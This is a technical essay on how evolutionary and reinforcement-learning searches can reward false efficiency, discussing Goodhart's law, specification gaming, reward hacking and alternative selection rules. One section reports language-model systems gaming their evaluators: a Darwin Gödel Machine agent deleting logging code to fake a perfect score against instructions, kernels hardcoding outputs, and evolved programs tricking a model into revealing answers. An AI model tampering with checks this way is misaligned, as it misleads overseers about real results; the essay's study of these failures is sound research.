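Removing the format penalty lowered the average score across eight benchmarks from 53.4 to 52.2. Scores rose on four benchmarks and fell on the other four, including drops of more than 8 points on WebArena and OSWorld-Verified, which test agents that work with websites and desktop software. Because this test removed the penalty from all groups, it does not show how much the rule for all-failed groups contributed.

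### What differs from evolution

A single policy has no non-dominated front that could keep a walking robot alongside an idle one. If the policy settles on standing still, it can find a better gait only by trying the right sequence of actions by chance. Gradient training makes a behaviour less likely without removing it, but when the policy almost never tries that behaviour, training can rarely reinforce it.

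The starting points can also differ greatly. The S1 robots never walked, whereas Qwen3-1.7B solved 88.8% of the MATH-500 problems before training, so its collapse was the loss of an existing ability. All-wrong groups can occur throughout such training, but each one puts the model at the floor on only one question.

When candidates tie exactly and there is no secondary objective, the two methods also differ: a failing population still drifts, but an all-wrong GRPO group does not push the model in any direction. With a secondary objective, GRPO can respond more strongly than proportional selection. Adding 900 to every robot's score slowed proportional selection, but doing the same to every reward in a GRPO group would leave the advantages unchanged.

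## Whether this is Goodhart's law or specification gaming

Robots that stand still to save energy and language models that give short wrong answers resemble the failures usually called Goodhart's law and specification gaming. Neither term is easy to apply here, because an idle robot can involve two separate failures.

The search can fail because selection favours bodies with less and less muscle, so the designer never gets a walker. Someone reading the energy figures can also mistake a motionless robot for an efficient one. Corucci and colleagues warned of both problems in the soft-robot study, but either can happen alone. If the designer plots distance against energy, nobody will think the search has succeeded, though it has still failed. And if neutral drift had removed the muscle, without any selection for low energy, the energy figures would be just as misleading.

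### Which proxy has failed

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) more precisely defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it.

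Under this definition, the proxy that fails is low energy use as a sign of efficiency. The energy and distance measurements are both accurate, since a robot without muscle does use no energy and travel no distance. Among robots that walk 5 metres, one with 30% of its body active needs half as much activity per metre as one with 60%, so a lower energy score indicates a more efficient robot, but this doesn't hold among robots that walk 0 metres.

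Manheim and Garrabrant describe four variants of the law. In the first, regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus random error:

proxy = goal + error

Selecting for a high proxy then also selects for large errors. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy predicts this many extra points of goal:

Var(goal) ÷ [Var(goal) + Var(error)]

Var is the variance, which measures spread. If the two variances are equal, a candidate 4 points above average on the proxy should be about 2 points above average on the goal. Selection still improves the goal, but by less than it improves the proxy. Suppose distance is the goal and the total score is the proxy. If every robot travels zero metres, Var(goal) is zero, and a better total predicts no extra distance. The formula fits this case, but the description does not, because energy is not random error.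 The designer included it in the score on purpose, and offspring inherit it.

Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss a measure with several causes, only some of which relate to the goal. This is closer to the robot case, since a robot can get a low energy score by moving efficiently or by having no muscle. They conclude that selecting on such a measure while ignoring the unrelated causes either worsens the regressional effect or leads to the second variant.

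That second variant, extremal Goodhart, occurs when selection pushes a measure to extreme values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. It fits the idle robot best, though imperfectly. Low energy use indicates efficiency among robots that walk equally far, but not among robots that don't walk. Selection did not push the S1 robots into that second group, because they started there and never left. The error arises instead when a reader interprets S1's energy figures in the same way as those of materials that could walk. A cleaner example is the language models whose answers first became shorter with little loss of accuracy, and then became shorter and wrong.

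Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene rather than just select. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure without improving their learning. Evolution selects among bodies, so this variant does not apply to the search itself. It would apply to an engineer who saw low energy figures for S1 and removed muscle from a working robot, hoping to make it efficient.

The last variant, adversarial Goodhart, involves another agent with goals of its own, such as people who breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A voxel robot has no goals, so this doesn't apply.

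These models assume a single measure, although Manheim and Garrabrant expect similar dynamics with several and mention evolution as an important form of selection pressure. So Goodhart's law applies only loosely to the idle robot, and it describes the mistaken reading better than the search.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the strong form is more likely if very large gaps between measure and goal are common enough. When every candidate travels zero distance, saving energy cannot reduce that distance, so the effect looks like the weak form. Selection for low energy use could still do harm that does not appear in any score, if it removes the muscle that a first walker would have needed.

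### Specification gaming and reward hacking

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on the specification, not on the learning algorithm, which did what it was rewarded for.

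Reward hacking is a closely related term from reinforcement learning. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected total reward under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward for the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but isn't hackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

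Under this definition, whether the pair is hackable depends on which policies are in the set. If all the robots travel exactly zero metres, they tie on distance, so none can beat another on distance while losing to it on energy, and the pair is unhackable. If we add a robot that walks 5 metres with 60% of its body active, it beats the idle robot on distance but loses on energy, so the pair becomes hackable. A motionless robot that happens to sprawl a centimetre further than the idle one would have the same effect, because the definition, like Pareto dominance, counts any difference, however small.

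Skalse and colleagues proved that this standard is very hard to meet. If the set contains every possible policy, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equally. If the set is finite, then under a technical condition there is always an unhackable reward outside these two cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that condition in a correction to the theorem. A population of robots is finite, but this does not guarantee that energy is an unhackable reward.

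### The case for calling the idle robot gaming

The argument has four premises:

1. The designer wanted a robot that travels far on little energy.
2. The specification is the whole selection rule, including the energy objective.
3. The idle robot does well under that rule.
4. The idle robot does not travel.

If all four are true, the robot satisfies the specification without achieving the intended outcome, which is how Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming. The first and last are not in dispute. The second matches their usage, since they count auxiliary rewards and the training environment as part of a task's specification.

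The third premise is the weak one. The idle robot beats the other motionless robots, but it has the worst possible score on the main objective. The Lego arm got the reward it was trained to maximise, while the idle robot gets only the part for saving energy. If the specification requires both distance and low energy use, a robot that covers no distance has not satisfied it. However, if the specification is a weighted sum, it rewards only the total, which a robot can raise by saving energy alone.

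Another objection is that the search may simply not have found a walker. If every student in a class fails an exam and the teacher ranks the papers by handwriting, the student with the neatest paper comes first without having cheated. This ranking may be pointless, but it would do no harm if a passing paper always ranked above the failures.

A narrower definition of reward hacking, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024 and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, supports this objection. Hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true reward than some reference policy, and the proxy correlates with the true reward under that reference policy. If distance is the true reward and the reference is another motionless robot, the idle robot does no worse, so it is not hacking. The correlation condition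 also fails, because a distance that never varies cannot correlate with anything. The idle robot does worse than a robot that walks, however, so whether it meets the first condition depends on the choice of reference.

### A counterfactual test

Both objections raise the question of whether the selection rule would still prefer the idle candidate if a working one were available. If so, the specification is at fault and "gaming" is a fair description. Otherwise, the rule is sound on this point and the search failed to find a robot that walks. A designer can test this by adding a working robot, from another run or built by hand, to the final population and seeing which one survives.

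Under a weighted sum, the answer depends on the weights. Take the robot from the first example that travels 10 metres with 60% of its body active, and the idle one with 5% active. With a weight of 1 on distance and w on energy, the rule prefers the idle robot if

−5w > 10 − 60w

which means w is above about 0.18. Below that weight, an idle winner shows only that the search found no such walker. Above it, the idle robot would win even with the walker beside it.

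For a fair comparison, the working candidate must also be the one that scores best under the rule in question. Under the largest energy penalty, Bohez and colleagues' motionless Minitaur would have earned more reward than a fast gait but less than a slower, more economical one. A designer who tried only the fast gait would wrongly conclude that standing still earned more reward than any gait could.

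Under Pareto selection, NSGA-II protects the first real walker and the idle robot equally, as in the example with five robots, so it neither favours the idle robot nor removes it. By this test, the idle S1 robots were not gaming the selection rule, at least if the search used ordinary Pareto selection. But when there are several walkers, an idle robot can take the place of one of them, even if other walkers are sure to survive. In the earlier example of one selection step, NSGA-II dropped a robot that walked 8 metres and kept the one that never moved.

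The test only covers the choice between finished candidates. In the plateau problem of Brockhoff and colleagues, the string of all ones would survive if it appeared, even when the second objective rewards zeros. The specification therefore passes the test, but the second objective keeps the search from reaching that string. An energy objective could likewise keep a search from finding walking. This would be a fault in the specification, but "gaming" is an odd word for it, because no candidate has exploited anything.

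There may also be no working candidate to add. If no S1 body can walk on land, no choice of weights would have produced a walker, and the designer can only test the rule on made-up scores.

### Stories from digital evolution

Evolutionary searches have a long record of meeting a designer's measure in unwelcome ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts. The table applies the counterfactual test, which the paper does not use, to four of them.

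| Search | What the score measured | What evolved | Against a working candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Sims's virtual creatures | Average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of them somersaulting | Would beat a slow walker |
| Peter Krcah's jumpers | How far the block that started lowest rose from the ground | Tall poles that kicked off and fell head first, lifting the foot | Would beat a real jumper, with nearly ten times the usual score |
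| Repair of a faulty sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list | Would tie |
| Program repair with a limit on processor use | Tests passed within the limit | Programs that slept forever | Unknown |

The falling towers and the somersaulting poles are gaming by any definition, but unlike the idle robot, they scored well on the main measure. Sims's towers did cover ground quickly. An earlier version of Krcah's experiment measured jumping by the height of the centre of gravity, and it sometimes produced a static tower that scored highly despite being as motionless as the idle robot.

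Sims stopped the falling by giving each creature time to settle before measurement began. The S1 robots' small distances came from sprawling and unfolding, so the same precaution might have removed most of that distance. That would have brought their scores closer to an exact tie at the minimum, but it would not have produced a robot that walked.

The sorting program shows that the test needs a rule for ties. A correct program would also have passed, so selection would have favoured neither it nor the broken one. If the search had also minimised program size, the one that returned an empty list would probably have won. A specification is already at fault if it gives a working candidate and a useless one the same score, even before a secondary objective breaks the tie.

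The sleeping programs most resemble the idle robot. They stayed within the limit on processor use because they computed nothing. Lehman and colleagues do not report how these programs scored on the repair tests, so we cannot tell whether a working program would have beaten them. The limit was also a cut-off rather than an objective to minimise, so sleeping might have kept a program under it without improving the program's fitness.

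In another repair experiment, the score compared each program's output with target files. One program deleted those files, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score. When all candidates tie for the best main score, any secondary objective would decide which ones survive, just as it does when they all fail.

A small robot that travels far can owe both its size and its distance to a flaw in the simulator. Some of Cheney and colleagues' soft robots shrank to a few cells, which made the simulator use larger time steps. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps and the simulator pushed them back up, so the robots vibrated across the floor. A search for distance and low material use would have ranked such a robot highly on both.

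We can't tell from this how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the runs that went as planned. They write that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution, but they don't estimate how often it happens across all runs.

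Choosing examples for surprise also distorts which failures appear. A somersaulting pole is more likely to be reported than a robot that lies still and has a low energy score, and a designer who believed that score would not notice a failure to report. Krakovna and colleagues' list of around 60 examples has the same limitation. Both collections show that these failures occur and how they work, but estimating their frequency would require someone to inspect every run in a defined set.

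### When a language model writes the mutations

In many newer systems, a language model rewrites program code to produce offspring, and an automatic evaluator scores them. Sakana AI built one such system, the AI CUDA Engineer, to speed up CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a later evolutionary search from the same company. On 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard benchmark, its kernels ran on average 3.13 times as fast as the reference code. When the team excluded tasks with known flaws, the average speedup fell to 1.49 times.

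One flawed task ended with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list had only one number, so the output was always 1. An evolved kernel wrote 1 directly and ran about 124 times as fast as the reference.

The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 only partly reflects cheating, because the team also excluded more than 80 tasks, most of them for inefficient reference code. In one of these tasks, a kernel multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. The kernel did this correctly and ran 51 times as fast as the reference, but the comparison was misleading because the reference did the multiplication wastefully.

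Such results can also distort later research. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) filters Sakana's public archive before using it as a comparison. For each of 59 problems, a reviewing program rejects the fastest kernel if it games the task or merely calls existing library code, then moves on to the next fastest.

In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system adds the offspring to an archive of possible parents. The paper used this system to reduce a fault in which the underlying model wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. The score ran from 0 to 2, with up to 1 point if the evaluator found no imaginary calls in an agent's logs, and then up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model.

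After 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 and partly solved the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 without solving it. The evaluator used special markers to recognise imaginary calls, and this agent had deleted the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The counterfactual test can be applied directly here, because the same archive contained a better agent with a lower score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms this is causal Goodhart, because the edit changed the measure without fixing the fault.

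Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents. They report that this kind of exploit was more frequent when the functions were visible.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the reverse of the idle robot case. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of a prompt, and the team evolved programs to decide which results to discard. In two of four runs in one batch, the best program scored 95.6, the same as a model that discards nothing, because it had discarded nothing. Both programs lacked a small piece of code, so they returned the full list of tokens instead of only the most important ones, and the evaluator did not check the list's length.

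The team corrected the two programs and retested them with 88% of the stored results discarded. The programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the team's own best method. Before the correction, they had done all the work without saving anything, unlike the idle robot, which saves all the energy by doing no work.

In a longer run, a program using the same exploit displaced one that worked. At iteration 1,073, the best program discarded most of the stored results and scored 90.7. By iteration 1,264, a program that kept all of them had taken the lead with 95.6, and the search did not retain the earlier program.

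A secondary measure can also be false. *Vulcan* (2025) describes an early experiment in which a language model evolved rules for managing a cache, a small store of frequently used data. After 50 iterations, the rules appeared to beat a simple first-in, first-out rule by 3% to 5.1%, but part of the gain came from under-reporting how much extra data they stored about each object. Checking the accuracy of the secondary measure would have revealed this problem, but it would not reveal a problem with the idle robot, because the robot's energy figure is accurate.

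*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of failure when AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system, was applied to 67 mathematical problems. Some searches drifted towards stable but trivial solutions. Others exploited incomplete checks, such as testing for positivity only at selected points when it has to hold everywhere. In a side experiment, programs could question a cheap language model about a hidden function, and the best ones evolved to trick it into revealing the answer.

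An exploit does more damage in an evolving population than in a single program, because it can become a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread a useless strategy through the population. Suppose 99 kernels are each 1.5 times as fast as the reference and one exploit appears to be 120 times as fast. If the search chose parents in proportion to speedup, the exploit would produce about 45% of the next generation.

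## Selection rules that keep the main objective first

Weighted sums and ordinary Pareto dominance both reward a robot for saving energy even if it cannot move. Several other rules give distance travelled more influence on selection. Remedies such as heavy mutation or evoNSGA-II's caps on model size help prevent small candidates from taking over the population, but they do not prioritise either objective.

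The four motionless robots, with 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of their voxels active, can be used to compare the rules. Suppose the search picks each parent by drawing two robots at random, possibly the same one twice, and keeping the better one. Under ordinary Pareto dominance, the robot with fewer active voxels always wins, so the expected average falls from 30% active voxels in the population to 17.5% in the parents. If energy had no influence on selection, the expected average would stay at 30%.

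### Lexicographic ordering

A lexicographic rule compares candidates on the main objective and uses the secondary one only to break ties. Luke and Panait (2002), in *Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure*, used such a rule to control bloat in genetic programming. When two trees have equal fitness or equal rank, their method selects the smaller one. In two experiments, this reduced tree size while fitness stayed good, particularly when combined with a limit on tree depth.

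Any robot that walks beats the idle robot under this rule, however much energy it uses. But if every robot travels zero metres, energy decides every comparison, and the parents' average falls to 17.5%, just as under Pareto dominance. In the 6-parity problem, where all trees with fewer than 11 nodes make 32 errors, the rule would favour single-node trees. Luke and Panait's good fitness results don't apply here, because they came from searches that could find good trees.

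Once robots can walk, the rule has the opposite drawback. Measured distances rarely tie exactly, so energy hardly ever affects selection. A robot that covers 5.00 metres with 60% of its body active beats one that covers 4.99 metres with 10% active. Rounding distances to the nearest half metre would give energy more influence, but a robot that crawls 0.2 metres would then tie with the motionless ones and lose to the idle robot, which uses less energy.

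Carvalho, Mota Dias and colleagues added a similar tie-break to lexicase selection and called the method Lexi². Lexicase selection picks a parent by going through the test cases in random order and keeping only the candidates that do best on each. If several remain at the end, the standard version picks one at random, while Lexi² picks the smallest and chooses at random only between candidates of equal size. This helps to control bloat, but when all candidates fail in the same way, they all tie, and large trees lose the equal chance that a random choice would give them.

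### Gating by a threshold

Gating counts a secondary objective only for candidates that pass a threshold on the main one. NSGA-II's designers provided a way to do this when they extended their algorithm to problems with constraints. Their rule, constrained domination, works as follows:

- If only one of two candidates meets the constraints, it wins.
- If neither meets them, the one with the smaller total violation wins.
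- If both meet them, ordinary Pareto dominance applies.

If the constraint is to travel at least 1 metre, all four motionless robots miss it by 1 metre, so none beats another, whatever their energy use.

This does not quite restore neutral drift, because NSGA-II still applies crowding distance within a front. The four robots now share one front but differ in energy. If two can survive, the algorithm keeps the 0% and 60% robots because they are at the ends of the energy range. This assumes the crowding calculation skips the distance objective, on which all four tie. The survivors average 30%, compared with 10% under ordinary Pareto dominance. The search therefore keeps the most muscular body as well as the idle one. For true neutral drift, the program would have to choose among failing candidates at random.

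The NSGA-II paper compared constrained domination with a method that ranks candidates by their objectives, by their constraint violations, and by both together. The tests used four problems, with populations of 100 and up to 500 generations. Constrained domination generally gave better results, and on one problem many of the other method's final candidates still violated the constraints.

These tests are weak evidence about a search in which every candidate fails the main objective, because candidates that met the constraints were within reach. In some standard constrained problems, such candidates are so easy to find that an algorithm can solve the problem without any rule for handling constraints. Examples include a gearbox design, a two-bar truss and a water problem.

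A gate also doesn't limit the influence of the secondary objective among candidates that pass. With a threshold of 1 metre, the lowest-energy robot on the front would travel barely more than 1 metre. In language models, a brevity bonus given only for correct answers is also a gate, and one of the two runs with a fixed bonus still collapsed.

A minimal criterion limits which candidates can be selected for novelty, rather than for energy. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that an objective can itself misdirect a search. Their alternative, novelty search, selects only for behaviour that differs from what the search has already produced. It can waste effort on behaviour unrelated to the task, so in 2010 they proposed a version in which candidates must also meet a minimal criterion.

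If the criterion is to travel 1 metre, no motionless robot meets it, and the search is random until a robot travels that far. This removes any selection pressure towards low energy use, but also the guidance that novelty could have given. A designer can start from a robot that already meets the criterion, but none is available when every candidate fails.

### Alpha-domination

Ikeda and colleagues proposed alpha-domination to remove dominance-resistant solutions, the poor candidates that survive because they are extreme on one objective. The designer sets the minimum that a gain on one objective is worth on another. For objectives where lower values are better, the rule calculates this for each objective i:

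gᵢ(x, y) = fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y) + Σ αᵢⱼ[fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(y)]

The sum covers every objective j other than i, and one unit of objective j is worth at least αᵢⱼ units of objective i. Candidate x alpha-dominates y if no gᵢ is above zero and at least one is below zero. When every α is zero, this is ordinary Pareto dominance.

Suppose a metre of distance is worth at least 20 percentage points of active voxels, and a percentage point is worth at least 1 millimetre. We can then compare a robot that walks 5 metres with 60% of its voxels active to the idle robot:

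- For energy, the walker is 60 points worse, but its 5 metres are worth 100 points, so g is 60 − 100 = −40.
- For distance, the walker is 5 metres better, and its extra 60 points cost it 0.06 metres, so g is −5 + 0.06 = −4.94.

Both values are negative, so the walker dominates the idle robot, which it could not do under ordinary Pareto dominance. The rule still allows trade-offs, so a robot that walks 4 metres with 30% active would stay on the front alongside the 5-metre walker.

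When every robot travels zero metres, however, the idle robot alpha-dominates all the others because it uses less energy, and the exchange rate converts that saving into an advantage on distance too. The parents' average again falls to 17.5%.

Ikeda and colleagues tested the rule on their three-objective problem, in which the best trade-offs (the true front) have y = 0 and x between 0 and 20. They used the same α for every pair of objectives. With α at 1/3, candidates gathered close to the true front, but the rule accepts only the half of it between x = 5 and x = 15. With α at 1/9, it accepts 80% of the front. With α at 1/100, it accepts 98%, but more poor candidates survived.

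The lost ends of the front may include designs that someone wants. For example, a robot that walks 1 metre with 5% of its voxels active uses 5 percentage points of activity per metre, while the 5-metre walker, with 60% active, uses 12. With the exchange rates above, the faster robot still eliminates the slower one, because its 4 extra metres offset 80 points of activity and it uses only 55 more.

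### Counting the secondary objective some of the time

Selection can also ignore the secondary objective in most comparisons. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, did this in an experiment on why networks evolve modules, which are clusters of nodes with many connections inside them and few between them. Their networks had to decide whether an eight-pixel image contained certain patterns in both its left and right halves. One treatment selected for accuracy alone. The other also selected for low connection cost, measured by the squared lengths of all connections, but counted cost only 25% of the time to make selection for accuracy stronger.

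The table gives the results of 50 runs per treatment, each lasting 25,000 generations. Clune and colleagues measured how fast the networks adapted by moving perfectly accurate ones to a related task, in which a pattern in either half was enough.

| Measure | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy of the best network | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
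| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median generations to adapt to the related task | 65 | 3 |

Here the secondary objective, low connection cost, also improved accuracy, the main one. Clune and colleagues suggest that this is because low-cost networks have fewer connections to tune, and mutations in a modular network disturb less of it. They also searched for the most accurate network at each combination of cost and modularity. Many runs that selected only for accuracy had stayed among high-cost, non-modular networks, away from the best ones. Selecting for low cost as well moved populations out of those areas, much as rewarding 1-bits moved the search along Brockhoff and colleagues' plateau.

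Clune and colleagues report similar results after substantially changing the 25% figure, so the experiment does not show that this figure was responsible. Their networks also earned partial credit for every image they classified correctly, so selection could favour the more accurate ones.

If the program decides separately for each comparison whether energy counts, three quarters of the comparisons between motionless robots are settled at random, and the robot with less muscle wins the rest. The parents then average about 26.9% muscle. The shift in each generation is a quarter as large as when energy always counts, but it is in the same direction, so it could still remove most of the muscle over a long run. Mutation could offset this smaller shift more easily, though.

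Connection cost can fall even when selection doesn't reward low cost. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) evolved recurrent networks to predict a chaotic system and selected for prediction alone, yet connection cost still fell. When Clune and colleagues selected for accuracy alone, their networks' connection cost often stayed high. A designer therefore can't tell which will happen without a run that leaves connection cost out of selection.

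### Small differences in distance

The S1 robots probably did not tie exactly, because they all sprawled a little. The table shows which robot wins when each rule compares the idle robot with three others. Both gates use a threshold of 1 metre, and alpha-domination uses the exchange rates above.

| Rule | Against 0 m, 60% active | Against 0.01 m, 40% active | Against 5 m, 60% active |
|---|---|---|---|
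| Pareto dominance | Idle robot | Neither | Neither |
| Lexicographic ordering | Idle robot | Sprawler | Walker |
| Constrained domination | Neither | Sprawler | Walker |
| Pass-or-fail gate | Neither | Neither | Walker |
| Alpha-domination | Idle robot | Idle robot | Walker |
| Energy counted 25% of the time | Idle robot in 25% of comparisons, otherwise neither | Sprawler in 75%, otherwise neither | Walker in 75%, otherwise neither |

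Lexicographic ordering and constrained domination both prefer a robot that gains one centimetre by sprawling over one that stays idle. Under Pareto dominance, neither robot dominates the other, because the idle one saves 40 points. Alpha-domination prefers the idle robot because it treats that saving as worth 4 centimetres, which is more than the sprawling robot gains.

Designers can also check whether the difference between two candidates is larger than the noise. Boonma and Suzuki propose a rule for this, called α-dominance, in *A Confidence-based Dominance Operator in Evolutionary Algorithms for Noisy Multiobjective Optimization Problems*. Their α is a level of statistical confidence, not an exchange rate. The program takes 30 measurements of each candidate and uses a classifier to check whether the two sets of scores are distinct. If they are, candidate A wins only if at least one of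 its measurements dominates each of B's, and the reverse is not true.

On one two-objective problem with moderate noise, this version of NSGA-II ended at an average distance of 0.11 from the true front, compared with 0.28 and 0.58 for two earlier methods. When normally distributed noise was stronger, it had no consistent advantage on a second measure that also reflects how well the candidates cover the front.

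Under this rule, energy would still affect the comparison when every candidate fails the main objective. Suppose the distances of the idle robot and the 60% robot are just noise from the same distribution. The classifier can still tell the two robots apart by energy alone. The idle robot wins whenever its best distance is at least as good as the other robot's best, which happens about half the time, and it can never lose. The odds would be the same with a single noisy measurement.

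A designer would therefore need to test the difference in distance separately, treat robots as tied if the difference is unreliable, and choose between tied robots at random. If the simulator gives the same result every time, the repeated tests would also need small changes, such as a different starting position. This requires many more simulations per robot.

### Behavioural diversity and finer measures

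None of these rules makes walking easier to find. At best, they stop energy from affecting selection while every candidate fails, so the population drifts randomly. To do better than drift, the search needs task-related differences among the failing candidates.

A reward for unusual behaviour, such as Mouret and Doncieux's diversity objective, can separate candidates that all fail the main objective. Suppose four robots travel zero metres, but their bodies rise and fall by 0, 0, 1 and 4 centimetres. Each robot's average difference from the other three is about 1.67 centimetres for the first three and 3.67 for the last, so selection favours the one that bounces most. Idle robots also score lower as they become more common.

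The measure of behaviour has to distinguish between candidates that all fail the main objective. If it recorded only where each robot ended up, all four would tie again. It also has to leave out differences that don't matter, since a search can spend a long time exploring them. Even so, novelty search, which selects only for new behaviour, has quickly solved some deceptive tasks on which searches that selected for the objective consistently failed.

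The idle robot stays on the front if energy remains an objective, even when diversity is added. Combining diversity with a gate on energy would avoid this, because the search would select for diversity until a robot walks and only then count energy.

A finer measure of the task can also distinguish between candidates that fail. For walking, the program could record how long a robot holds its body off the ground. Such a measure helps only if better scores bring candidates closer to the goal. In 6-parity, a tree that returns the first input and a tree that returns the second both make 32 errors, but on different cases. Lexicase selection can distinguish between them, yet neither is closer to a solution. Designers also have to watch for candidates that score well without doing the task, since a tall, rigid tower would hold most of its body off the ground without walking.

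Making the task smaller may work better. A three-node tree can solve parity for two bits, and each further bit requires at least two more nodes. A search that adds one bit at a time would never need to find all 11 nodes at once. However, the intermediate trees would have to survive each change of task, and the earlier parity experiments did not try adding bits this way.

### Easier environments first

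Corucci and colleagues tested a form of staging with their soft robots. They expected walking to evolve more easily in robots that had first evolved in water. It is easier to start moving there, and selection should have useful differences to act on from the beginning.

Each run lasted 9,000 generations. The population spent the first 4,500 in one environment, and then the researchers moved all of it abruptly to the other. They ran the experiment 15 times in each direction, using only the intermediate material S3, and compared the results with S3 populations that spent all 9,000 generations in one environment.

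Robots that evolved first in water and then on land travelled further on average than those that evolved only on land, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the runs, the robots that started in water had the better front across the whole range of distance and energy. This is encouraging, but a few exceptional runs can determine a pooled front. The robots that started in water had only half as long to adapt to land, though, so even an equal result would count in favour of starting there.

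Some of the robots reused what they had evolved in water. In several lineages, swimming tentacles became shorter and turned into legs.

Robots that evolved first on land and then in water swam less far than those that had evolved only in water (p < 0.01), although their pooled front was better in one region close to the ideal of high speed and low energy use. Their average distance fell almost to zero at the switch to water. The energy and material objectives were still active then, so selection may have briefly favoured small bodies with little muscle. This could have contributed to the poorer swimming, but Corucci and colleagues did not test it. A run that suspended both objectives after the switch would show whether it did.

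We can learn little from the experiment about escaping the floor, because S3 robots could already evolve to move on land. Staging also can't help if no body can succeed in the final environment. Corucci and colleagues estimate that an S1 body would need about a thousandth of normal gravity to sag as little as an S4 body does. A search could evolve S1 walkers in such weak gravity and then increase it, but the walkers would collapse before gravity reached normal strength.

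Corucci and colleagues suggest changing the physics gradually or using an environment with both land and water. The environments can also evolve. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017), agents learn to navigate mazes that evolve alongside them and become more complex. A single run produced a wide variety of mazes and successful paths through them. But this kind of search has no fixed goal, so it might never produce the particular maze a designer needs solved.

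### Stepping stones below the threshold

A strict threshold can discard candidates that would have led to better ones. Suppose one robot vibrates its way across 1.1 metres, while another takes clumsy steps for 0.8 metres but uses less energy and has more room to improve. With a threshold of 1 metre, constrained domination always prefers the vibrating robot, whereas ordinary Pareto dominance would keep both.

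A lower threshold reduces this risk but lets in more candidates that barely work. Designers can also raise the threshold during the run, for example by setting it to the population's median distance. If robots pass by matching the median, this fails when none of them move. The median is then zero metres, every robot passes, and selection depends on energy use. The threshold therefore needs a fixed minimum that a motionless robot cannot meet.

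Gating also loses any early help the secondary objective could have given. If Clune and colleagues had ignored connection cost until a network was perfectly accurate, it might never have affected selection in many of their runs. At least half of the runs that selected for accuracy alone had not produced a perfect network after 25,000 generations.

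## How to check results for false efficiency

Anyone interpreting a low energy score has to find out whether the robots work and, if they don't, whether selection removed their muscle. The checks below start with the easiest. Researchers have used unactuated controls, matched comparisons, ablations and direct inspection in experiments, though mostly where some candidates worked. Tracking selection differentials and rerunning the search without selection are proposals that follow from the theory.

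### An unactuated control

An evaluator can measure how much of a robot's distance comes from sprawling by simulating the same body with every muscle held still. If an S1 robot shifts its centre of mass by 0.010 metres with its muscles on and 0.009 metres with them off, the muscles add only 0.001 metres, so the robot has not walked.

The control has to last as long as the original test. Corucci and colleagues gave each robot a fixed number of muscle cycles, so robots with a slower rhythm had more time to sprawl.

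Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Reward*, ran a similar control on 119 simulated soft robots by holding all their actuators at one constant length. The median scores were 0.06 for walking on flat ground, −0.03 for carrying a box and 0.05 for walking down steps, compared with 6.81, 1.06 and 3.62 with trained controllers. The experiment shows that the control is practical. It does not show that the control would expose a failed search, because these robots could move and Zhang used the control to validate another measure.

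Zhang also ran a pilot to find tasks that were too hard. A hand-designed body scored 0.10 on a climbing task, compared with 7.7 on flat ground, so Zhang dropped the climbing task. Testing a few hand-built S1 bodies on land could have given a similar early warning.

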